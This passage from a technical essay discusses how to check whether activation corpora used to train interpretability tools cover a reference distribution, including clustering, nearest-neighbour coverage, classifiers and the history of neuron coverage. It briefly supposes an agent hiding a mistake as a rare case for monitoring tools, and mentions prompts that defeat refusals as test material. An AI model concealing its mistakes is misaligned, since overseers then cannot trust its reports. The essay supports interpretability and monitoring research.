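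Using too few clusters hides gaps inside larger groups. In one of Rumbelow's experiments, each prompt consisted of a number, a colour in brackets and a different final colour, such as "40 (blue) red". The experiment used 50 prompts for each of the six ordered pairs of red, blue and yellow. At a coarse setting, the activations formed three regions, one for each final colour. At a finer setting, they formed six, nearly all matching the ordered pairs.

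Suppose an activation corpus had all of these prompts except the 50 with yellow in brackets and red at the end. With three regions, the red region would hold 20 percent of the corpus and 33 percent of the reference, a ratio of 0.6. With six regions, the missing pair's region would be almost empty. Coarse clusters separate activations by their most prominent features, so they can hide a gap in a less prominent one. However, 29 regions matched the colour pairs less well than three did, because the regions were finer than the pairs.

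The number of documents limits how many clusters can be used. With 10,000 documents and one activation from each, 500 equal clusters would hold 20 documents each on average, which is enough to recognise a ratio of 0.2. With 10,000 clusters, more than a third would be empty by chance. A team can run the check with, for example, 100, 500 and 2,000 clusters, and take a gap more seriously if the same texts fall in thin clusters each time.

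### How much variance k-means explains

In a weekend experiment, one researcher tested whether k-means clusters that describe activations well are natural groups. The experiment used Pythia-70M, a small model with 512-dimensional activations. With about 4,000 and 16,000 clusters, k-means explained 72 to 87 percent of the variance at two middle layers.

The original post had claimed that k-means explained up to 90 percent of the variance, about as much as SAEs that use more than 100 features per activation. Readers who tried to reproduce the result noticed that the post calculated explained variance differently from the SAE figures. After the correction, k-means did about as well as basic SAEs but worse than stronger ones, which often explain more than 90 percent. The researcher concluded that the result was evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

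He then ran k-means on random data and tentatively reported 70 to 85 percent. He hadn't checked the code and told readers not to trust the figure. There is reason for caution. For normally distributed data with equal variance in d directions, K clusters can explain at most

1 − K^(−2/d)

of the variance of new data. With 16,384 clusters and 512 directions, the maximum is about 4 percent. So the random data probably had most of their variance in a few directions, as real activations often do, or the calculation had an error.

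If the random data did have this uneven variance, the comparison would suggest that high explained variance is weak evidence that activations form separate groups. When data vary mostly along a few directions, clusters can explain much of the variance even if the data form one continuous cloud.

A coverage check can use clusters with arbitrary boundaries, just as a survey can use age groups with no natural boundary at 30. But finding examples in an arbitrary cluster is weaker evidence that the corpus covers that region. In Shafran and colleagues' results, going from 1,000 to 32,000 k-means clusters lowered the squared error by only 22 to 28 percent for both Gemma layers and the later Llama layer. Activations in the same cluster still differed considerably, so a corpus can have many examples in a cluster and lack some of the variation within it.

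### Whether the clusters are stable

K-means starts from random centres and can end with different clusters each time. Hawasly and colleagues ran it from ten starting points to reduce this variation. In exemplar partitioning, the result depends on the order of the texts, because the first activation in a new area becomes its exemplar.

Rumbelow measured this by building clusters from the same data in five different orders and matching them by the direction of their means. The measure of agreement was the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions. Clusters with many, tightly grouped members were the most stable. To rank them from a single run, Rumbelow used

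D = log₁₀(number of members × c²)

where c is the length of the average of the members after scaling each to length one. It is 1 if they all point the same way and smaller if they spread out. The fifth of clusters with the highest D had an average agreement of 0.80 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the lowest fifth. This held for about 300, 1,200 and 4,900 clusters.

To deal with unstable clusters, researchers can repeat the clustering with different random starts and record the occupancy ratio of each reference activation's cluster in every run. An activation whose ratio is low in nearly all the runs probably lies in a real gap. If its ratio is low in only one run, a cluster boundary may have happened to fall between the two corpora. Dropping all unstable clusters instead would remove many of the small ones, where rare material is most likely to be.

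### Whether clusters follow words or subjects

Activations can group by the current word instead of by the subject of the text. Shafran and colleagues sampled 50 clusters from each of their 12 mixtures and had a language model label each one as narrow or broad. Narrow clusters were limited to a specific word or context, while broad ones covered a theme such as films or emotions. In Gemma-2-2B, the clusters became narrower as their number rose. In Llama-3.1-8B, most stayed broad even with 32,000 clusters.

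A cluster for the word "in" will have plenty of members in almost any English corpus, so an occupied cluster doesn't show that the corpus includes, for example, medical texts. Finer clusters may help, since the informal project on Qwen found separate clusters for "in" after a verb, at the start of a sentence and in medical contexts.

The share of a text's tokens in each cluster does carry information about its subject. In another experiment on Gemma-2-2B, Rumbelow described each text only by these shares, then trained linear classifiers to recognise properties such as news topic, sentiment, a person's profession and the language of the text. With 203 clusters, the classifiers were 82 percent as accurate as classifiers trained on the average activations, and with 20,295 clusters they were 90.5 percent as accurate.

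These percentages somewhat overstate how well the clusters do, because guessing also gets some answers right. With 203 clusters the accuracy was 79 percent, compared with 96 percent for the full activations. If guessing is right half the time, the clusters kept only about 62 percent of the full activations' improvement over guessing. Still, the result supports comparing cluster shares between corpora, particularly with many clusters.

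If a model's clusters mostly correspond to words, researchers can average the activations over each passage and cluster the averages. This loses information about individual tokens, so it should supplement the main check. They should also read random members of each cluster, because the members closest to the centre can make the cluster look more uniform than it is. In the Qwen project, a language model correctly distinguished between 20 texts from one cluster and 20 texts from different clusters about 97 percent of the time. But with 64 clusters, the 20 texts from each cluster were the 0.01 percent of its members closest to the centre.

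### Whether clusters match the model's own boundaries

A region of activations would be a natural unit for a coverage check if the model responded in much the same way to everything in it. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found signs of such regions. They took the activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer, moved from A to B in small steps, and ran the rest of the model on each intermediate vector. At each step they measured

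d(α) = distance between F(A) and F(A + α(B − A))

where α goes from 0 to 1 and F gives the activation after the last layer.

For three pairs of dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For three pairs of similar prompts, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed gradually. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions and the similar ones probably lie in the same region. With 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and did not occur in models with random weights.

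A few corpus activations might represent a whole k-means cluster fairly well if the cluster lay within one stable region. If it crossed a boundary between regions, the corpus could contain activations from only one side. Janiak and colleagues didn't compare stable regions with clusters. They report that Gemma was an exception, and that the difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in larger Qwen2 models.

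The same method could test whether clusters reflect differences that matter to the model's output. At the layer the tool reads, researchers would interpolate between pairs of reference activations from the same cluster and between pairs from neighbouring clusters. If jumps were much more common between clusters than within them, that would suggest the clusters reflect such differences. Without such a result, researchers can treat a cluster boundary only as a convenient way to divide the data.

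### Regions that no text reaches

An empty region isn't a gap if no text can produce activations there, but this can be hard to determine. A model will compute an output from any vector researchers insert, including the intermediate vectors in Janiak and colleagues' experiments, so getting an output doesn't show that a text could have produced the vector.

Even carefully constructed vectors differ from real ones. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations by combining SAE features. When they matched the number of features and the angles between them to those in real activations, the model responded similarly to both. But the flat areas around the artificial activations, where small changes barely affect the output, were less pronounced than around real ones. Real activations seem to have structure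 that these combinations lack. This is a reason not to assume that the corpus should contain every plausible combination of features, though it doesn't prove that no text could produce any of the artificial vectors.

Fitting clusters to activations from a reference set of real texts avoids most of this problem, because every cluster then contains activations that at least one text produced. Dividing the space into a grid, or creating new points halfway between known activations, can produce cells or points that no text reaches.

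A cluster's centre is an average, and the model may never produce an activation there. If k-means put all twelve months in one cluster, the centre would be in the middle of the ring, where there are no months. A team writing texts for a thin cluster should therefore aim for real reference activations in the cluster, not its centre. Exemplars are useful targets because each is a recorded activation with a known text.

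The version of the model also affects which regions a text can reach. In Rumbelow's secret-word test, the original Gemma model had no activations in the clusters that revealed the words, even for the same conversations and token positions. If a reference includes activations from fine-tuned models, some of its clusters may stay empty no matter how many texts a team runs through the original model. The team should fill those clusters with activations from the fine-tuned version.

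If a region is empty in both corpora, the check can't show whether the model never produces activations there or the reference is too narrow. Both explanations remain possible even after a failed search for suitable texts, because the team may not have thought of the right kind. The team can add a new source to the reference, such as transcripts from a new group of users, and see whether any of its activations lie unusually far from all existing centres.

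## Testing whether better coverage makes a better tool

If a team adds texts to fill a gap and finds that the gap has closed, it still doesn't know whether the better coverage improved the tool. The tool may already have handled those activations well, or it may have improved only because it had more training data. To tell these cases apart, the team has to train the tool more than once.

### The three-way experiment

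The experiment compares tools trained on three corpora:

- the original activation corpus
- the original corpus plus N targeted texts, meaning texts that the team found or wrote so that their activations fall in the gap
- the original corpus plus N random texts from the same source as the original

The targeted and random texts should supply equal numbers of activations, and all the tools should have the same size, settings and number of training steps. If a language model wrote the targeted texts, it should also write the random ones, on subjects picked at random. Otherwise, a difference between the tools could come from the style of generated text. A fourth corpus with N random texts from the reference is a harder comparison, because it tests whether searching for gaps works better than sampling texts the tool will be used on.

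Before looking for gaps, the team should divide the reference documents into two parts. It uses one part to fit the clusters, find the gap and write the targeted texts, and keeps the other for testing the tools. The same clusters then separate the test activations inside the gap from those elsewhere. The main result is

targeting effect = (error in the gap with random texts) − (error in the gap with targeted texts)

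Training is partly random, so each corpus needs several runs with different seeds. Suppose the targeting effect averages 2 percentage points over the runs, with a standard deviation of 1 point. With three seeds, the 95 percent confidence interval is −0.5 to 4.5 points, so the true effect could be zero. With five seeds, it is 0.8 to 3.2 points. Each run should draw new random texts, and new targeted texts from a larger pool, so that the interval also reflects variation from the choice of texts.

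| Inside the gap | Elsewhere | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted texts beat random texts | No difference | The gap was harming the tool, and the targeted texts helped |
| Targeted texts beat random texts | Targeted texts do worse | The tool improved on one kind of text at the expense of others |
| Targeted texts beat random texts | Targeted texts also do better | The targeted texts are better training data in general, perhaps because they are cleaner |
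| Both help equally | Any result | More data helped, and targeting added nothing |
| Neither helps | Any result | The gap was harmless, the texts were unsuitable, or the test can't detect the benefit |
| Targeted texts do worse than random texts | Any result | The targeted texts differ from real texts in the gap |

A tool that improves in the gap can still get worse overall. If the gap accounts for 5 percent of use, a 10-point improvement there adds 0.5 points to the overall result, while a 1-point loss elsewhere subtracts 0.95. The team might accept a lower overall result if the rare cases matter most, such as an agent hiding a mistake.

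When neither set of texts helps, the team can check whether the original tool did any worse inside the gap than elsewhere. If it didn't, there was probably little to fix. The team can also create a gap on purpose to find out whether the test is sensitive enough. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends judging coverage measures for software tests of neural networks by how they respond to deliberately injected faults and to a series of test sets, each containing the one before. For an activation corpus, a team could remove all the Korean texts, then train tools with none, a quarter, half and all of them restored. If the error on Korean doesn't fall as the team restores the texts, the experiment can't show much about subtler gaps.

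The fixed-size comparison by Karvonen and colleagues resembles the three-way experiment, but it changed the training task along with the texts.

### Why a filtered score proves nothing

Suppose a cluster holds 2 percent of the reference and 0.1 percent of a corpus of 100,000 texts, counting one activation per text. A team has a language model write 50,000 new texts, adds to the corpus 1,900 whose activations fall in the cluster, and reports that the occupancy ratio has risen from 0.05 to about 1. The filter guaranteed this rise, because any 1,900 texts with activations in the cluster would have raised the ratio just as much, even if they were random strings of characters.

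A fairer test of coverage measures the new corpus in a way the filtering didn't use, such as with a different method or at another layer. Even this doesn't show that the tool has improved. Li and colleagues also filter their generated texts, so the correlation they report between coverage and model performance is better evidence for their method than the coverage score alone.

### Nearest-neighbour coverage

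*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) introduces a coverage measure that uses neither PCA nor clusters. It tests whether an image generator's output includes the full variety of real images. In a coverage check for activations, the reference corpus replaces the real images and the activation corpus replaces the generated ones.

For each reference activation, the method finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference. The activation counts as covered if at least one corpus activation is within that distance:

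coverage = (number of covered reference activations) / N

where N is the number of reference activations. Even a perfectly matched corpus can score below 1. If both samples consist of independent draws from the same distribution, the expected score is

1 − [(N − 1) … (N − k)] / [(M + N − 1) … (M + N − k)]

where M is the number of corpus activations. The formula holds for any distribution and any number of dimensions. A reference activation is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours, counting both samples together, all come from the reference. With large samples of equal size, each neighbour has about an even chance of doing so, and the expected score is close to 1 − 1/2ᵏ. Naeem and colleagues use k = 5 and 10,000 points from each source, for an expected score of 0.969. The draws must be independent, so a team should take only one activation from each document.

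The same reasoning shows how the score responds to regions where the corpus is sparse. If the corpus sample has r times as many activations as the reference sample in some region, the chance that a reference activation there is covered is about 1 − 1/(1 + r)ᵏ. At k = 5, this is 97 percent for r = 1, 38 percent for r = 0.1 and zero for an empty region. The two samples should be equal in size, because a corpus sample ten times larger would raise r from 0.1 to 1 and make a sparse region look fully covered.

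Recall, an older measure, draws the neighbourhoods around the generated images instead of the real ones, so a few isolated images with enormous neighbourhoods appear to cover a great deal. When Naeem and colleagues added unusual generated images to two test sets, recall rose by more than 11 percent on faces and 15 percent on bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2 percent. Massive activations could inflate recall in the same way in an activation corpus.

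Nearest-neighbour coverage can find gaps that are smaller than a cluster. If k-means put all twelve months of the earlier ring example in one cluster, the occupancy ratio would be 1 even though the corpus contained only four months. With many examples of each month, nearest-neighbour coverage would be about one-third. But distances depend mostly on high-variance directions, so the method can miss a gap in a low-variance direction.

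The coverage score also depends on the representation. Naeem and colleagues converted artificial recordings of spoken digits to images and measured their coverage. The score was 0.020 with features from a network trained on photographs and 0.653 with features from an untrained network. A score for activations therefore applies only to the layer and scaling used.

Someone still has to look at the uncovered examples. DataEval's *How to detect undersampled data subsets*, a guide to a software package for checking image datasets, applies a related method to 2,000 handwritten digits and displays the least covered 1 percent. These include oddly shaped 2s and 7s, but the guide notes that others may just be outliers. Flagging a fixed share also means that some examples are flagged in every dataset, however good its coverage.

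### A classifier for telling the corpora apart

A team can also train a classifier to predict whether an activation comes from the reference or the activation corpus. It should use equal numbers from each and test the classifier on documents it wasn't trained on, or the classifier may simply recognise the documents. If the two corpora have the same distribution, accuracy will be about 50 percent. In general,

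best possible accuracy = 1 − overlap / 2

where the overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common.

Low accuracy doesn't rule out a gap. Suppose 5 percent of the reference is code, the corpus has none, and the rest of both is the same web text. The overlap is 0.95, so even a perfect classifier would be right only 52.5 percent of the time. The classifier's prediction for each activation is more useful. If p(x) is the estimated probability that activation x comes from the reference, then

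(corpus density at x) / (reference density at x) ≈ (1 − p(x)) / p(x)

This is an occupancy ratio for a single point. In the example, it is 0 for code and about 1.05 for web text, so the team can find the missing code by reading the reference texts with the highest p(x).

A classifier can detect low-variance differences that PCA, clusters and nearest neighbours all miss, and the team doesn't have to list them in advance. For example, it might detect that only the reference contains facts from a recent round of fine-tuning. But it can also be very accurate because of a trivial difference, such as text length or a marker at the start of each text. High accuracy is therefore a reason to look for the cause, but it doesn't prove that there is a harmful gap.

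The choice of classifier matters too. On the ring of months, logistic regression, a linear method, would do no better than chance because the two corpora have the same mean. A small neural network could learn which months are missing and reach about 83 percent accuracy, the best possible for that example.

### The tool's error in each domain

The most direct check is to run the finished tool on each domain of the reference. For an SAE, the error in domain d is the share of that domain's variance that the SAE fails to reproduce. Some domains are hard for any SAE, so the error needs a baseline. A team can train a second SAE of the same size on a random sample of the reference and calculate

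excess error(d) = (error of the tool on d) − (error of the baseline on d)

As with explained variance, the team should first deal with massive activations. To test an activation explainer, the team can measure how often it gives wrong answers to questions with known answers.

This check can reveal problems in domains that look well covered. If excess error is high and the corpus has few examples of the domain, it makes sense to add texts. If excess error is high despite plenty of examples, the cause may be poor training labels or too small a dictionary. If there are few examples but excess error is near zero, the gap in coverage may be harmless.

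Averaging a tool's results over a domain can hide rare failures. An SAE might reconstruct Korean chats accurately and still have no feature for sarcasm, because sarcasm accounts for little of the variance. Nearest-neighbour coverage or a classifier might detect that the corpus lacks sarcastic texts, but neither tests whether the tool can interpret them.

### What happened to neuron coverage

Software engineers have long tested a similar idea under the name of neuron coverage. For ordinary programs, they measure code coverage, the share of the code that runs during a set of tests. This is not very informative for a neural network, which runs much the same code on every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a measure based on neurons instead:

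neuron coverage = (neurons with an output above t for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

where t is a threshold that the user chooses. With t = 0.75, the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered between 58 and 84 percent of the neurons in three networks. *DeepXplore* concluded that neuron coverage was a much better measure than code coverage of how thoroughly tests exercise a network.

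It was less clear whether tests with higher coverage also find more defects. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that earlier successes probably came from searching for adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) rather than from high coverage.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) altered images to fool eight networks. They raised coverage by adding a term to the attack's objective that spread activity more evenly across neurons. From the resulting 2,095 sets of test images, they calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network, for different networks, attacks and thresholds. Only 2 were strongly positive, and 33 were negative.

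Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural and the predictions less balanced. Harel-Canada and colleagues began one experiment with 30 images of each digit and raised coverage by about 40 percent. The network then classified 45 percent of the images as the digit 8, which already activated more neurons than most other digits.

Part of the negative correlation may come from the method, because the term that raised coverage competed with the aim of fooling the network. As the researchers gave this term more weight, the average success rate fell from 65 to 35 percent. But they also analysed images from *DeepXplore*'s own software and found no strong positive correlation there either. They claim only that neuron coverage is a poor target for generating tests, not that it is useless.

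They offer two explanations. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as cats, foxes and cars, so neurons may be the wrong unit to count. And even if one neuron detected only vehicles and another only stop signs, a single image with both would cover the two neurons without showing how the network handles either object alone.

Coverage-driven tests can find different defects from other tests, even when they find fewer. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared them with tests that follow the network's gradients to find inputs it gets wrong. The coverage-driven tests found fewer defects and improved robustness less. But *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) found that retraining with the gradient-based method couldn't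 repair the defects that coverage-driven tests had uncovered.

Newer measures use more of the structure of the activations but have their own problems. Kim and colleagues reviewed one that adds up the absolute values in each layer's covariance matrix. Adding tests can lower this sum. For example, a neuron with outputs of 10 and −10 has a variance of 100, and adding outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Counting a test only if it raises the score makes the result depend on the order of the tests, and shuffling them changed the score by up to 10 percent. The last layer also contributed more than 89 percent of the total, so a low score in an earlier layer would barely affect it.

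Counting clusters avoids the first problem, since adding a test can't empty a cluster. But it can make a tiny dataset look complete. Kim and colleagues divided the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, into 40 clusters, so 40 images, one from each cluster, were enough to cover them all.

*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) responded to the criticism by limiting coverage to what the test is about. It measures how thoroughly a set of prompts tests whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. The researchers ran PCA on the model's activations for 100 harmful prompts, kept 64 directions, and grouped the prompts into 32 clusters by their positions along those directions. Their six measures count how many of these directions, clusters and combinations of them a set of test prompts reaches.

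They then added different kinds of prompts to a starting set and averaged the results over three models. On one of their two benchmarks, the changes were:

| Added prompts | Five older neuron-level measures, average change | Six new measures, average change |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +8.7% | +5.8% |
| Harmless prompts | +21.6% | +0.8% |
| Prompts known to defeat the model's refusals | +9.6% | +7.7% |

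The older measures gave the most credit to irrelevant prompts, while the new ones gave them almost none. This supports measuring coverage against a reference that represents the intended use. But the new measures scored prompts that defeat refusals only slightly higher than an equal number of ordinary harmful prompts. And although the comparison shows that the measures rank sets of prompts sensibly, it doesn't show that raising the score causes a test to find more failures.

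Experience with neuron coverage shows that a plausible coverage score can stop being informative once someone generates data to raise it. This experience doesn't transfer directly to interpretability tools, because it comes from test sets meant to expose mistakes rather than activations used to train a tool.

### Statistics of the data and variables of the model

Some interpretability researchers object that PCA, clustering and SAEs find patterns in the activations that may not be the variables the model computes with. Suppose a model takes two numbers, x and y, and all the data lie on a complicated curve. The model doesn't use the curve and treats x and y as independent. Its activations may still form a curve, which a researcher could mistake for part of the computation.

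Another example is a small network that approximates x² with a fixed weighted sum of ten neurons' outputs. The result depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, not on the nine perpendicular to it. PCA ranks directions by variance, so it won't necessarily single out the one that matters. If the activation corpus lacked variation along one of the other nine, PCA would show a gap, but filling it would not help a tool learn how the network calculates x².

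SAE features can have a similar problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that seemed specific to reasoning across 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets. When they inserted a few tokens associated with these features into text without reasoning, between 45 and 90 percent of the features became active. A corpus could therefore cover most "reasoning" features with texts that contain words typical of reasoning but no reasoning.

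Researchers can respond to the objection by changing an activation along a direction and checking whether the output changes. This test identifies directions that have no effect. It doesn't show that a direction with an effect is one of the model's own variables, because a direction close to the right one would also change the output.

Another reply is to use gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in an activation. In the x² example, the gradient always points along the one direction that matters. A coverage check could use the same information to rank directions:

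importance of v = (vᵀ C_ref v) × (vᵀ G v)

Here C_ref is the covariance matrix of the reference, and G is the average of g gᵀ, where g is the gradient at each reference activation. The importance is zero for the nine directions without an effect, however much the activations vary along them. But gradients describe only the effect of small changes. Janiak and colleagues found that a model's output can stay almost constant over some distance and then jump, so a larger change along a direction with a small gradient can still affect the output. Using gradients also means accepting part of the objection, because they contain information about later layers that the activations alone lack.

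Defenders of activation-based methods also point out that a description can be useful without matching the model's own variables. Someone who monitors a model may only need to know that it has detected a red square, not whether it represents colour and shape separately. This argument is reasonable for monitoring, but less convincing for predicting how the model will behave in a new situation.

The objection is stronger against the methods of a coverage check than against its aim. If the activation corpus and the reference had exactly the same distribution, they would also match on every variable that later layers compute from an activation alone, including variables nobody has identified, because each is a function of the activation. In practice, a check compares only summaries, such as variances and cluster shares, which may leave out the differences that affect the model's computation.

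Even a perfect match doesn't ensure that a tool learns the right variables. Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, and the corpus contains equal numbers of blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. An SAE with four features could learn blue, red, square and circle, with two features active for each object. But it could instead learn one feature for each of the four combinations, and its training favours this solution because only one feature is active for each object. Adding more examples of all four objects would not change that.

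If a corpus passes every check, researchers can rule out missing data as a cause of a tool's mistakes, as far as the checks can detect it. The tool may still fail to describe the model's own computation. A low reconstruction error doesn't show that it succeeds, because that error, like the checks, is a statistic of the activations. At least one measure in the three-way experiment should therefore depend on the model's behaviour. For example, researchers could change an activation and test whether the tool's description of it correctly predicts what the model does.
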